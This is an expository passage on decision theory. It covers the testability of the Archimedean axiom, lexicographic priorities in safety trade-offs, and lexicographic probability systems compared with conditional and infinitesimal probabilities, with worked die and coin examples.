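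Confirming the axiom is also difficult, because it covers infinitely many triples of lotteries. Two choices can confirm it for one triple, by showing that one mixture of the best and worst lotteries is better than the middle lottery and another is worse. A single choice can, however, refute a particular strict priority. For example, someone who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of death for a dollar does not put survival strictly first.

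The same problem arises for measurements such as length, where, under the corresponding axiom, enough copies of a small quantity will exceed any larger one. Narens (1974), in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms*, argues that nobody can verify such an axiom empirically except in trivial cases, and proves that it does not follow from the other axioms in any interesting case. The proof uses the compactness theorem of logic. If, for every number n, the other axioms allow a small quantity such that n copies of it fall short of a larger one, then they also allow a quantity that falls short however many copies we take. Similarly, the lexicographic agent is the limit of agents with ever larger finite weights.

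Dale (2022), in *The Model Theory of Falsification*, proves a similar result for choices without risk. The axiom is separability, which says that there is a countable set of options such that, whenever two options differ in value, some member of the set lies between them or ties with one of them. A complete and transitive ranking must be separable to have a real-valued utility. Adding separability to a theory of preference stated in first-order logic does not rule out any more finite sets of observations, because any finite pattern of preferences that the theory allows also occurs in a countable set of options, where separability holds automatically. Dale quotes the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls such an axiom "a price we have to pay" for using a mathematical model.

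An axiom that is untestable alone may still have testable consequences when combined with others. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) quotes Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker's warning that nobody has clearly identified what continuity implies for finite data beyond a condition called solvability. This is a good reason not to extend the result to theories without independence. When preferences over lotteries satisfy independence, the weight bound rules out any such unidentified consequence of continuity.

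The restriction to finite menus also matters. In the earlier example, if an agent who prefers the dollar to nothing sets the dial to exactly zero, no finite weight is consistent with that single choice. In practice, an observer would need to distinguish zero from 1/(2M), the setting an agent with weight M would choose. With a weight of 200,000, the agent sets the dial to 0.0000025 and accepts a risk of death of about one in 160 billion. A real dial has limited precision, so the menu it offers is finite.

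Observers may have evidence other than choices. If a company or computer program follows a written rule, anyone who reads the rule can see whether it compares levels in order or adds them up.

### A replacement or a local copy?

A strict priority and a large weight therefore describe past behaviour equally well, but they can lead to different next choices, because a weight always implies an exchange rate. Blume and colleagues connect the Archimedean axiom to the old idea in economics that enough of one good can always induce a person to give up some of another. A weight of 200,000 makes a 0.0005 chance of survival worth 100 units of wealth. This rate has no effect on the ranking while survival comes in steps of 0.001, because no option on the menu offers a trade at that rate, but option C does offer one.

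*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) looks for such trade-offs in published reward functions for self-driving cars. It calculates indifference points, the mixtures of a good outcome and a crash that have exactly the same value as something in between, which must exist under the Archimedean axiom. Under even the most risk-averse reward function, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. A penalty that looks severe beside the other terms in a reward function can therefore still allow far too much risk.

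One could conclude that strict priorities are unnecessary in practice. Real menus are finite, and nobody can estimate a chance of survival to twenty decimal places, so a planner who knows the range of likely options can calculate a large enough weight and use standard theory. The exchange rate this weight implies may even be an advantage, since it allows the trade-offs that Huemer wants.

The other conclusion is that the planner's real aim is the strict priority, and the weight reproduces it only for certain menus. The technician planner recalculates M from each day's jobs and vehicles, but the order of the two aims stays the same. Shakerinava and colleagues state such an aim without a weight in an axiom they call Safety First, under which a lottery with any chance of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery. *LexiSafe* (2026), a method for training agents to put safety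 before reward, tests the weighted alternative with crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000, because the order of the aims does not determine which number to use.

The weight bound is compatible with both conclusions, and which one is right depends on how the planner would respond to option C. A planner who would raise M to restore A to first place has a strict priority and is using the weight as a tool for calculation. If the planner would instead accept the 0.0001 loss in survival for the extra 100 units of wealth, they never had a strict priority, even if every earlier choice was consistent with one.

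## How can beliefs be ranked instead of values?

The strict priorities so far have put one aim before another, such as survival before money, but a strict priority can also hold between possibilities. Someone who bets on the roll of a die usually ignores the chance that it will land balanced on an edge. But if two bets are otherwise equally good, and only one also pays out on an edge, it seems sensible to take that one. This person has ordinary preferences about money, but treats an edge as so unlikely that it can only break ties.

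According to Pedersen and Alexander, Leonard Savage mentioned the idea of lexicographic probabilities as early as 1954, in *The Foundations of Statistics*. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel gave it axioms in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (1991). The agent in their theory has one scalar utility function and a ranked list of probability distributions over the same states. They call this list a lexicographic probability system, or LPS. Each option has one expected utility under each distribution, and the agent compares the options' vectors of expected utilities lexicographically.

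### Why probability zero causes trouble

In subjective expected utility theory, the standard theory for events without known probabilities, the agent assigns a personal probability to each state of the world and ranks acts by their expected utility. If the agent gives an event probability zero, what an act yields in that event doesn't affect its expected utility, so the agent is indifferent between acts that differ only in that event.

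An agent who gives a possible event probability zero may therefore refuse a free bet on it. Suppose someone offers the agent a free ticket that pays $1,000 if the die lands on an edge. Refusing is weakly dominated, because it is no better in any state and worse in some. But an agent who gives edges probability zero is indifferent, and so may refuse. Admissibility, the requirement never to choose a weakly dominated option, rules this out, but de Finetti's test against sure loss allows it, since the agent loses nothing when the die lands on a face. In the framework of Pedersen and Alexander, an agent who treats a bet on a possible event as worthless passes de Finetti's test and fails only a stricter one based on weak dominance.

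The other consequence is that the agent cannot update beliefs on an event that had probability zero. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, which is zero divided by zero if B has probability zero. An agent who gave zero probability to the die landing on an edge or corner therefore has no defined beliefs after learning that it did not land on a face. The agent's preferences don't determine those beliefs either, because they rank all acts equally in that event. This is a serious gap for planning, since a complete plan covers situations the planner does not expect.

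Giving every state a positive probability would solve both problems, but Blume and colleagues think this is too restrictive for games, where the states that matter to a player are the strategies the other players might choose. Higashi and Hyogo (2008), in *Lexicographic Expected Utility with a Subjective State Space*, explain that banning probability zero would rule out equilibria in pure strategies, in which each player is certain which strategies the others will choose. Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, describe the same conflict with two players, Ann and Bob. If a rational Bob would never take some action, Ann cannot be certain that Bob is rational and also give that action a positive probability. With a ranked list of distributions, her first can cover only Bob's rational actions, and later ones can cover the rest.

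### Horse races and roulette wheels

Blume and colleagues work in a setting that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. They find Savage's framework somewhat more appealing because it does not assume that any probabilities are known, but Anscombe and Aumann's is easier to work with. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, explain that it has two kinds of uncertainty, represented by a roulette wheel with known chances and a horse race with unknown chances. An act assigns a roulette lottery to each possible winner of the race. After the race, a spin of the wheel determines the prize.

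The known chances can be used to measure the unknown ones. A bet on a horse gives the best prize if the horse wins and the worst prize if it loses. A wheel gives the best prize with probability q and the worst prize otherwise. The agent's probability that the horse will win is the value of q at which the agent is indifferent between the two.

The mixture αx + (1 − α)y of acts x and y gives, in each state, x's lottery with weight α and y's lottery with weight 1 − α. The axioms also use preference given an event. The agent prefers x to y given an event S if the agent prefers x to y once both acts are changed to yield the same lotteries outside S. Independence guarantees that it does not matter which lotteries these are. An event is Savage-null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event.

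The standard theory keeps completeness, transitivity, independence and the Archimedean axiom, with acts in place of lotteries, and adds two axioms:

- Nontriviality: the agent prefers some act to some other act.
- State independence: the agent ranks lotteries in the same way given any state that is not Savage-null.

All these axioms hold if and only if there are a scalar utility u and a single probability distribution p such that the agent ranks acts by

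Σ p(ω)u(x_ω),

where the sum runs over all states ω and x_ω is the lottery that act x gives in state ω. The distribution is unique, and the utility is unique up to its zero point and unit. An event has probability zero exactly when it is Savage-null, so in this theory an event either has a positive probability or never matters at all. Blume and colleagues want a third category, of events that have probability zero in the agent's main beliefs but still matter.

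### Keeping the Archimedean axiom within each state

To make room for such events, Blume and colleagues weaken the Archimedean axiom so that it applies only within a single state. If the agent prefers x to y and y to z given a state, then given that state, some mixture of x and z must be better than y and another must be worse. Within any one state, no outcome is infinitely better than another. But the axiom no longer requires that a large enough gain in one state can make up for a loss in another.

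With this change, the axioms hold if and only if there are a scalar utility u and an LPS (p₁, …, p_K) such that x is at least as good as y exactly when

(Σ p₁(ω)u(x_ω), …, Σ p_K(ω)u(x_ω)) ≥_L (Σ p₁(ω)u(y_ω), …, Σ p_K(ω)u(y_ω)).

Every level uses the same utility function but different probabilities. The number of levels never needs to exceed the number of states. If one level is enough, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

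The proof reduces the problem to Hausner's theorem. Given any one state, the agent's preferences satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a scalar utility function represents them. By state independence, the same utility function works for every state that is not Savage-null. Each act then becomes a list of utilities, one per state, such as (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) for three states. The agent's preferences over these lists are still complete and transitive and satisfy independence, so Hausner's theorem gives linear functions U₁, …, U_K whose values the agent compares lexicographically. The lists form a space with one dimension per state, so K cannot exceed the number of states.

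Apart from a constant, which makes no difference, each of Hausner's functions is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. These weights can be turned into probabilities. Improving an act in one state can never make it worse overall, so no level-1 weight is negative, and dividing the level-1 weights by their total gives p₁. A level-2 weight may be negative, but only in a state whose level-1 weight is positive, since otherwise an improvement in that state would make the act worse. Adding a large enough multiple of level 1 to level 2, which the uniqueness clause in Hausner's theorem allows, therefore removes every negative weight. Suppose two states have weights (½, ½) at level 1 and (1, −1) at level 2. Adding twice the first pair to the second gives (2, 0), and dividing by the total gives p₂ = (1, 0). The same method works at every later level.

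Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, uses the LPS in this example to describe someone who thinks the first state only very slightly more likely than the second. A bet that pays $1 in the first state is better than one that pays $1 in the second, because the two tie at level 1 and the first is better at level 2. But a bet that pays any more than $1 in the second state is better than both. Both states have probability ½ at level 1, so the second is not infinitely less likely than the first. Level 2 can therefore refine a comparison between likely states as well as cover unlikely ones. Dekel and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses in order of plausibility. For example, someone may be confident that a coin is fair but have a second, less plausible hypothesis that it favours heads.

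### Two bets on a die

Blume and colleagues illustrate the theory with a die that can land on any of its 6 faces, 12 edges or 8 corners. The agent's first distribution, p₁, gives each face probability 1/6. The second, p₂, gives each edge probability 1/12. Both give each corner probability 0. The agent's utility equals the number of dollars they receive.

Bet x pays $v if the die lands on the face marked 1. Bet y pays $1 if it lands on the face marked 2 or on any edge. The expected utilities are (v/6, 0) for x and (1/6, 1) for y. For stakes near a dollar, the ranking from best to worst is:

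| Bet | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x with v = 1.01 | 0.1683 | 0 |
| y | 0.1667 | 1 |
| x with v = 1 | 0.1667 | 0 |
| x with v = 0.99 | 0.1650 | 0 |

If v is more than 1, the agent prefers x, and if v is less than 1, the agent prefers y. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie at level 1, and y is better at level 2 because it also pays on edges. No value of v makes the agent indifferent. When v is more than 1, a bigger prize on edges doesn't change the preference for x. If y paid $1 on the face marked 2 and a million dollars on an edge, the agent would still prefer x with v = 1.01, because x is worth a sixth of a cent more at level 1.

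Let v = 1, and suppose the agent prefers y to x and x to a bet that never pays. The standard Archimedean axiom fails for these three bets. A mixture of y and the worthless bet, with weight α on y, has expected utilities (α/6, α). For every α below 1, the mixture is worse than x at level 1, so no such mixture is better than x, although the axiom requires one. The weakened axiom still holds because, given any single state, the agent prefers more money.

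The roulette yardstick also fails here. If the best prize is worth 1 and the worst 0, a bet on the edges has expected utilities (0, 1), and a wheel that gives the best prize with probability q has (q, q). The agent prefers the wheel for every positive q and the bet when q is zero. Since no q makes the agent indifferent, no real number can serve as its probability of an edge.

But on a finite menu, a single distribution can replace the LPS, just as one large weight can replace a strict priority between aims. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, prove this for any finite set of acts. The single distribution gives most of its weight to p₁, a small share to p₂, a small share of that share to p₃, and so on. If v must be a whole number of cents, an ordinary agent who gives the edges a total probability of r and divides the rest equally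 among the faces ranks x and y correctly for every v when r is positive and below 1/601. If v could vary by tenths of a cent, r would have to be below 1/6,001. The same nested mixture appears in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), where a principal uses an LPS over the participants' possible types to choose a mechanism, or set of rules for them to follow.

For real dice, a small ordinary probability seems better than an LPS. A die does occasionally balance on an edge, and a large enough prize for that outcome should outweigh a sixth of a cent. Blume and colleagues concede that such events might seem "rather arcane" and base their argument on games. In a game, giving an unlikely action a small probability would depart from the equilibrium itself, and which actions are unlikely depends on which equilibrium the players expect.

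### How much of an LPS is real?

Only the first distribution, p₁, is unique. In an LPS with no redundant levels, replacing p₂ with a weighted sum of p₁ and p₂ leaves every preference unchanged, provided the sum is still a probability distribution and the weight on p₂ is positive. Adding a multiple of level 1 to level 2 has the same effect in Hausner's theorem. In the die example, the average of p₁ and p₂ gives each face probability 1/12 and each edge 1/24, so there is no fact about whether the agent's level-2 probability of a particular edge is 1/12 or 1/24. The ratio between two edges' probabilities is meaningful, because p₁ gives both edges zero and any replacement multiplies their level-2 probabilities by the same factor. At level k, p_k can be replaced in the same way by a weighted sum of p₁, …, p_k with a positive weight on p_k.

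Preferences do determine which states take priority. One state is infinitely more likely than another if it first receives positive probability at an earlier level, so every face is infinitely more likely than every edge. For events that contain several states, Blume and colleagues define the relation in terms of preferences. An event S is infinitely more likely than a separate event T if, whenever the agent prefers one act to another given S, the agent still prefers it given that S or T occurs, whatever the two acts yield in T.

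Comparisons between states do not always carry over to events. Suppose a coin can land on heads, tails or its edge, with p₁ = (½, ½, 0) and p₂ = (½, 0, ½). Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge. A bet that pays 2 on heads ties at level 1 with a bet that pays 1 on heads or tails, and wins at level 2 by 1 to ½. If the second bet also pays 2 on the edge, its level-2 value rises to 1½, making it the better bet. Changing the payoff on the edge has reversed a preference based on the payoffs on heads and tails, so the event "heads or tails" is not infinitely more likely than the edge. The reversal is possible because heads has positive probability at both levels. It cannot happen with the die, whose faces and edges never have positive probability at the same level.

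### From state independence to admissibility

An event is Savage-null exactly when every distribution in the LPS gives it probability zero. With only two levels, corners are Savage-null, so the agent would be willing to refuse a free ticket that pays a million dollars on a corner. The original problem remains for those eight states.

To rule out Savage-null states, Blume and colleagues strengthen the state-independence axiom. The original axiom exempts Savage-null states, but now the agent must rank lotteries in the same way given every state. Since the agent is not indifferent between all acts, there is at least one state given which the agent prefers some lottery to another. The stronger axiom requires the same preference given every other state, so no state can be Savage-null. In the die example, the agent needs a third distribution, such as a p₃ that gives each corner probability 1/8.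 Corners are then infinitely less likely than edges, which are infinitely less likely than faces, but none of the 26 states is Savage-null.

The effect of this axiom depends on which Archimedean axiom accompanies it. Under the standard Archimedean axiom, a single distribution must give every state a positive probability, so all the odds are finite and a gain in any state can in principle compensate for a loss in any other. Under the weakened version, each state needs a positive probability in at least one distribution in the list.

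Admissibility follows. Suppose that x gives at least as much utility as y in every state and more in one state. Then x's expected utility is at least as high as y's under every distribution, and it is strictly higher under some distribution, because at least one gives positive probability to the state where x does better. So x is lexicographically better, and the agent takes the free ticket.

An agent who violates admissibility is less obviously inconsistent. Blume and colleagues prove a closely related principle from order and independence alone: if one act is at least as good as another given each event in a partition, and better given one of them, then it is better overall. An ordinary agent who gives edges probability zero obeys this principle. Given an edge, that agent is indifferent between $1,000 and nothing, so the agent has no preference there that the overall ranking must reflect.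 The agent violates admissibility only when we apply the utility function, which values $1,000 above nothing, to the state the agent ignores. Blume and colleagues therefore define admissibility in terms of utilities. The strengthened state-independence axiom makes this definition harder to reject, because it requires an agent who prefers $1,000 to nothing in one state to do so in every state.

### What to believe after a surprise

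Under the same axioms, the agent has beliefs conditional on any event that can occur. The conditional LPS given an event S is formed by discarding every distribution that gives S probability zero, applying the usual formula for conditional probability to each of the others, and keeping them in order. At least one distribution always remains, because there are no Savage-null events.

Suppose the agent with three levels learns that the die has landed on one of the four edges or four corners of the face marked 1.

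- Under p₁, this event has probability zero, so the agent discards p₁.
- Under p₂, it has probability 4/12, or 1/3. Each of the four edges had probability 1/12 and now has 1/4.
- Under p₃, it has probability 4/8, or 1/2. Each of the four corners had probability 1/8 and now has 1/4.

The conditional LPS has two levels, with edges at the first and corners at the second. Payoffs on edges, which could only break ties before the roll, now decide most choices. A bet of $1 on just one of the four edges has expected utilities (1/4, 0) and beats a bet of $1,000 on all four corners, which has (0, 1,000). If the agent had learned only that the die landed on the face marked 1, one of its edges or one of its corners, the conditional LPS would also have included p₁, with all its probability on that face.

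These beliefs match the preferences the agent already had. The agent compares two acts given S by making them identical outside S, so what happens there adds the same amount to both acts at every level and cancels. Levels that give S probability zero cannot separate the acts, so discarding them doesn't affect the comparison. Dividing each remaining level by its probability of S only changes that level's unit, which has no effect on a lexicographic comparison. An agent who plans ahead can therefore maximize conditional expected utility even at points that the plan was almost certain never to reach. Other descriptions of such beliefs start from conditional probabilities or use infinitesimal probabilities.

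### Ranked beliefs are not ranked values

Both kinds of ranking produce a vector of expected utilities. In Hausner's theorem, the utility function changes from level to level while the probabilities stay the same, whereas in an LPS the probabilities change and the utility function stays the same. When all the chances are known, an act yields the same roulette lottery in every state, so its expected utility is the same at every level. An agent with an LPS therefore ranks such acts by ordinary expected utility, and accepts a small enough known risk of death to get a dollar. An agent who refuses every such risk violates even the weakened Archimedean axiom, because the violation occurs within a single state.

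An LPS can also lead an agent to take risks that a strict priority for survival would rule out. Suppose an offer pays one cent if the die lands on the face marked 1 and kills the agent if it lands on an edge. If death has any finite utility, however low, the offer raises expected utility at level 1 and lowers it only at level 2, so the agent accepts. The same agent would refuse a known one-in-a-billion risk of death for a cent if death were, say, a trillion times as bad as a cent is good. Ranking beliefs gives priority to what happens in likely states, even when the most important outcomes occur in unlikely ones.

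Beliefs and values can both be ranked. Fishburn and LaValle combine Hausner's theory with Anscombe and Aumann's, and obtain utilities that are vectors and subjective probabilities that are matrices. Each state's matrix specifies how much each level of utility in that state contributes to each level of overall value. Lavalle and Fishburn (1991), in *Lexicographic State-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, find that whether a state is null then depends on the level. Lavalle and Fishburn (1992), in *State-Independent Subjective Expected Lexicographic Utility*, add the assumption that every outcome is available in every state, and show that each state must then be either completely null or completely essential. The matrices for essential states are lower triangular with positive numbers on the diagonal, like those in Hausner's uniqueness clause. Since the top left entry is positive, level-1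 utility in any essential state counts at level 1 overall, so no essential state can matter only for breaking ties.

All these theories take the list of states as given, although an observer may not know which possibilities an agent has in mind. Higashi and Hyogo infer these possibilities from preferences over menus, which are sets of options from which the agent will choose later. In their example, someone who used to love peanut butter has become allergic to it. The person's primary hypothesis is that the allergy will last, and the secondary hypothesis is that it will go away. The person prefers a menu with an orange and peanut butter to one with the same orange alone, because the allergy might go away. But a menu with only an orange that is even slightly more likely to be sweet is better than both, because the peanut butter matters only when the oranges are equally good.

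Higashi and Hyogo show that, in the shortest such representation, preferences over menus reveal which future tastes the agent has considered by each level of the hierarchy, but not the weights on those tastes. Because the utility function can vary from state to state, doubling the utilities in one state and halving that state's weight at every level changes no choices.

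## Are ranked probabilities the same as conditional or infinitesimal probabilities?

An LPS is one of three ways to describe beliefs about events that an agent is almost certain will not happen. Another takes conditional probabilities as basic, so the agent has beliefs given every possible event, including events with probability zero. The third uses a single probability distribution but allows some probabilities to be infinitesimal. With finitely many states, LPSs and infinitesimal probabilities can represent the same preferences, while conditional probabilities leave out some distinctions that affect choices.

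### Taking conditional probabilities as basic

In the 1930s, Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti started with conditional probabilities instead of deriving them from unconditional ones. Myerson brought the idea into game theory in 1986 under the name conditional probability system, or CPS. For a finite set of states, Blume and colleagues define a CPS as a collection of probability distributions p(· | S), one for each nonempty event S, with two properties:

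1. p(S | S) = 1.
2. If V is part of T, T is part of S, and T is not empty, then p(V | S) = p(V | T) × p(T | S).

If p(T | S) is positive, the second condition is the usual formula for conditional probability. If p(T | S) is zero, p(V | S) must be zero too, but the condition does not restrict p(V | T). A die can therefore have probability zero of landing on an edge, while each of its 12 edges has probability 1/12 given that it lands on one.

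It matters that a CPS covers every event. Halpern gives an example with four states, A, B, C and D, in which the agent has beliefs conditional only on pairs of states. A and B are equally likely, as are C and D, but C is twice as likely as A, and B is twice as likely as D. Together, these beliefs imply that C is four times as likely as itself. The second condition does not rule them out, because no pair contains another pair, but it does once the agent also has beliefs conditional on the set of all four states.

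We can turn an LPS into a CPS by keeping only the first distribution of the conditional LPS given each event. For the reverse translation, we find the smallest set of states that has probability 1 before the agent learns anything. The distribution given that set is level 1. We then remove those states and find the smallest set that has probability 1 given the remaining states, which gives the next level, and continue until no states are left. For the die, this gives the faces, then the edges, then the corners.

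This procedure never gives a state positive probability at two levels. The levels of the resulting LPS therefore have disjoint supports, where a distribution's support is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. On a finite set of states, every CPS corresponds to exactly one LPS with disjoint supports. Blume and colleagues interpret the first distribution as the agent's prior belief, and the second as what the agent would believe after learning that the true state is outside the support of the first.

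Requiring disjoint supports also makes every distribution unique. In the die example, replacing p₂ with the average of p₁ and p₂ would not change any preference, but disjoint supports rule this out because the faces would have positive probability at both levels. The axiom that characterizes disjoint LPSs is weaker than the standard Archimedean axiom but stronger than the version that applies only within each state. It requires that the states divide into groups, each infinitely more likely than the next, and that the Archimedean axiom holds given each group.

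Although a CPS and a disjoint LPS contain the same probabilities, Myerson's theory of choice differs from that of Blume and colleagues. Myerson assumes a separate preference ranking for each event, and each ranking satisfies the standard axioms, including the Archimedean one. Someone with these preferences may be indifferent to a free ticket that pays if the die lands on an edge, yet want the ticket after learning that the die landed that way. The initial indifference violates admissibility. In the theory of Blume and colleagues, a single overall ranking determines the preferences given each event, and under that ranking the agent takes the ticket.

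### What overlapping supports add

The coin in the previous section has p₁ = (½, ½, 0) and p₂ = (½, 0, ½) over heads, tails and edge, so heads is in both supports. The corresponding CPS gives heads and tails probability ½ each, and makes the edge certain only given that neither occurs. Translating this CPS back into an LPS keeps p₁ but changes p₂ to (0, 0, 1). The table compares three bets, described by their utility payoffs on heads, tails and edge. In the last column, ε is a positive infinitesimal.

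| Bet | Original LPS | Disjoint LPS | Infinitesimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1½) | (1, 2) | 1 + ε/2 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, ½) | (1, 0) | 1 − ε/2 |

Under the original LPS, (2, 0, 0) is preferred to (1, 1, 0), but adding a payoff of 2 on the edge to (1, 1, 0) reverses that preference. "Heads or tails" is therefore not infinitely more likely than the edge. Under the disjoint LPS, (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are equally good, so there is no strict preference to reverse, and "heads or tails" is infinitely more likely than the edge.

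The translation loses the fact that the agent considers heads more likely than tails, by an amount smaller than every positive real number. A CPS cannot express such a small difference. Halpern shows that no CPS can produce a preference this slight, however we define expected value for it.

Dividing heads into two states would make the supports disjoint again. Blume and colleagues imagine that someone might toss the coin dishonestly to guarantee heads. The distributions over honest heads, tails, edge and dishonest heads are then (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). Every bet on heads, tails and edge has the same expected utilities as before. But if nobody can tell honest heads from dishonest heads, nobody can bet on the difference, and no choice would reveal these probabilities, so Blume and colleagues do not consider disjoint LPSs general enough.

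### A single distribution with infinitesimal values

Section 3 used infinitesimals to turn a vector of utilities into a single number. They can also turn a ranked list of beliefs into a single probability distribution. Blume and colleagues prove that the axioms for an LPS without Savage-null states hold if and only if the agent ranks acts by expected utility for some real-valued utility and some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability. Expected utility is calculated in the usual way, but the probabilities come from an ordered number system that contains infinitesimals as well as the real numbers. If two such distributions represent the same preferences, their probabilities for each state differ by at most an infinitesimal.

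To convert a two-level LPS, give p₁ the weight 1 − ε and p₂ the weight ε. For the coin, this gives

- heads: (1 − ε)/2 + ε/2 = ½
- tails: (1 − ε)/2 = ½ − ε/2
- edge: ε/2.

The bet (2, 0, 0) then has expected utility 2 × ½ = 1, while (1, 1, 0) has ½ + ½ − ε/2 = 1 − ε/2, so the first is better. Adding a payoff of 2 on the edge to the second bet raises its expected utility by ε to 1 + ε/2, so it becomes the better one. Both rankings are the same as under the original LPS.

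The usual formula for conditional probability now works for every nonempty event. For example, the probability of the edge given tails or edge is ε/2 divided by ½, which equals ε. Rounding every conditional probability to the nearest real number gives the CPS. The philosopher Vann McGee proved a version of this correspondence and concluded that "these two approaches amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees because rounding removes the difference between ½ and ½ − ε/2, and a choice can depend on that difference.

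The coin's probabilities can be converted back to an LPS without this rounding. Their real parts give p₁ = (½, ½, 0). The coefficients of ε are (0, −½, ½), and adding p₁ to remove the negative number gives (½, 0, ½), which is p₂. Halpern proves that, for finitely many states, every infinitesimal-valued distribution has an equivalent LPS and vice versa. Two descriptions are equivalent if they rank acts the same way for every real-valued utility function. The choice of infinitesimal doesn't matter, so ε² or 5ε would work as well as ε.

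### Why multiplying probabilities matters

Probabilities also have to combine when one uncertain event follows another. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, shows that conditional probability systems cannot always do this. Suppose a lottery has two stages. The first gives outcome c with probability zero and otherwise leads to the second, which gives b with probability zero and a otherwise. If the agent learns that a did not occur, only b and c remain, and the agent's beliefs about the separate stages are consistent with any probability of b from 0 to 1.

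With infinitesimals, we can find the overall probability of b by multiplying the probabilities at each stage. If c has probability ε and the second stage gives b with probability ε, the overall probability of b is (1 − ε)ε, so b and c are almost equally likely given that one of them occurred. If the second stage instead gives b with probability ε², b is infinitely less likely than c.

Hammond wants a number system just rich enough for these calculations. He starts with ratios of polynomials in a single infinitesimal ε. The much larger system of hyperreal numbers would also work, but he finds it hard to interpret. One standard construction treats two infinite sequences of real numbers as equal if they agree at "almost all" positions, and either the odd positions or the even positions must count as almost all.

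### Three meanings of independence

Blume and colleagues compare three definitions of independence between two uncertain quantities:

- Product: the probability of each pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities.
- Preference-based: learning the value of one quantity never changes how the agent ranks bets on the other.
- Approximate product: the probability of each pair differs from such a product by at most an infinitesimal.

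If all the probabilities are positive real numbers, the definitions are equivalent. With infinitesimals, each is weaker than the one before.

For an example that satisfies only the weakest definition, suppose that two coins are slightly more likely to match than to differ. Heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability ¼ + ε, and the other two outcomes each have ¼ − ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. All four probabilities are infinitesimally close to ¼, so the approximate definition holds. But after seeing the first coin, the agent prefers to bet that the second will match it.

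Myerson found a case that satisfies the preference-based definition but not the product definition. In one version, the two quantities are the row and column of the following table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 − 2ε − 4ε² − 2ε³ − ε⁴ | ε | 2ε² |
| Row 2 | ε | ε² | ε³ |
| Row 3 | ε² | ε³ | ε⁴ |

In every row, column 1 is infinitely more likely than column 2, which is infinitely more likely than column 3. Learning the row therefore never changes the ranking of bets on the column. The same is true with rows and columns exchanged.

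However, no product distribution represents this agent's preferences. If one did, row 2 would be some number r times as likely as row 1. The two cells with probability ε are equally likely, so column 2 would also be r times as likely as column 1. The cell in row 3, column 1 is as likely as the one in row 2, column 2, so row 3 would be r² times as likely as row 1. The cell in row 1, column 3 is twice as likely as the one in row 2, column 2, so column 3 would be 2r² times as likely as column 1. The cell in row 2, column 3 would then be 2r³ times as likely as the top left cell, and the one in row 3, column 2 would be r³ times as likely. But the agent considers these two cells equally likely. The preference-based definition doesn't rule out this conflict because it only covers what happens when the agent learns the exact row or column, while these comparisons are between cells that differ in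 both row and column.

Even the product definition of independence can depend on an arbitrary choice of infinitesimals. In an example based on one of Halpern's, a car has two brakes, each of which fails with probability ε. If both fail with probability ε², the failures are independent, but if both fail with probability ε³, they are not. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases, because the agent first compares payoffs when both brakes work, then the sums of payoffs in the two states where only one fails, and finally payoffs when both fail. No choice between acts with real-valued payoffs could therefore show whether the failures are independent. For this reason, Blume and colleagues call quantities strongly independent under an LPS if the product definition holds for at least one equivalent infinitesimal-valued distribution.

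Halpern also considers a weaker notion that depends only on preferences. Event U is approximately independent of event V if learning U changes the probability of V by at most an infinitesimal. Unlike ordinary independence, approximate independence can hold in only one direction. For example, after learning that the first brake has failed, the probability that both have failed is still infinitesimal, but learning that both have failed makes it certain that the first has.

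### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the three frameworks can differ even when no supports overlap. Halpern credits one example to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Someone picks a whole number, and every number is equally likely. A CPS can describe this by giving each number probability zero at first, and giving the members of any finite set equal probabilities conditional on that set. No LPS can do the same, because the first distribution to give any number a positive probability would have to give every number that probability, and enough of these would add up to more than 1. An infinitesimal distribution can give each number probability ε. It also implies that a bet on all but one of the numbers is better than a bet on all but two of them, which the CPS does not show directly.

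In another example, each whole number is infinitely more likely than every smaller one. Larger numbers would have to come first in an LPS, but there is no largest number. Some of the preferences in section 3 have no top level for the same reason.

Both examples violate countable additivity, which requires the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events to equal the sum of their probabilities. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that if we require countable additivity and the agent can condition on a suitable range of events, CPSs again correspond exactly to LPSs of a certain kind. These LPSs may be transfinite lists, and each distribution must give probability 1 to some set that has probability zero under all earlier distributions.

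Infinitesimal probabilities remain more general than LPSs even with countable additivity. In Halpern's example, the states have probabilities

½ + ε, ¼ − ε, ⅛ + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, 1/32 + ε/4, …

As with the coin, the real parts give a first distribution. The coefficients of ε are negative at every second state, and the method for the coin would remove these negative values by adding a multiple of the first distribution. The second state needs a multiple of at least 4, the fourth at least 8, the sixth at least 16, and so on, so no finite multiple is large enough for every state. Halpern proves that no other LPS is equivalent to this infinitesimal-valued distribution either. Every LPS, however long, does have an equivalent infinitesimal-valued distribution.

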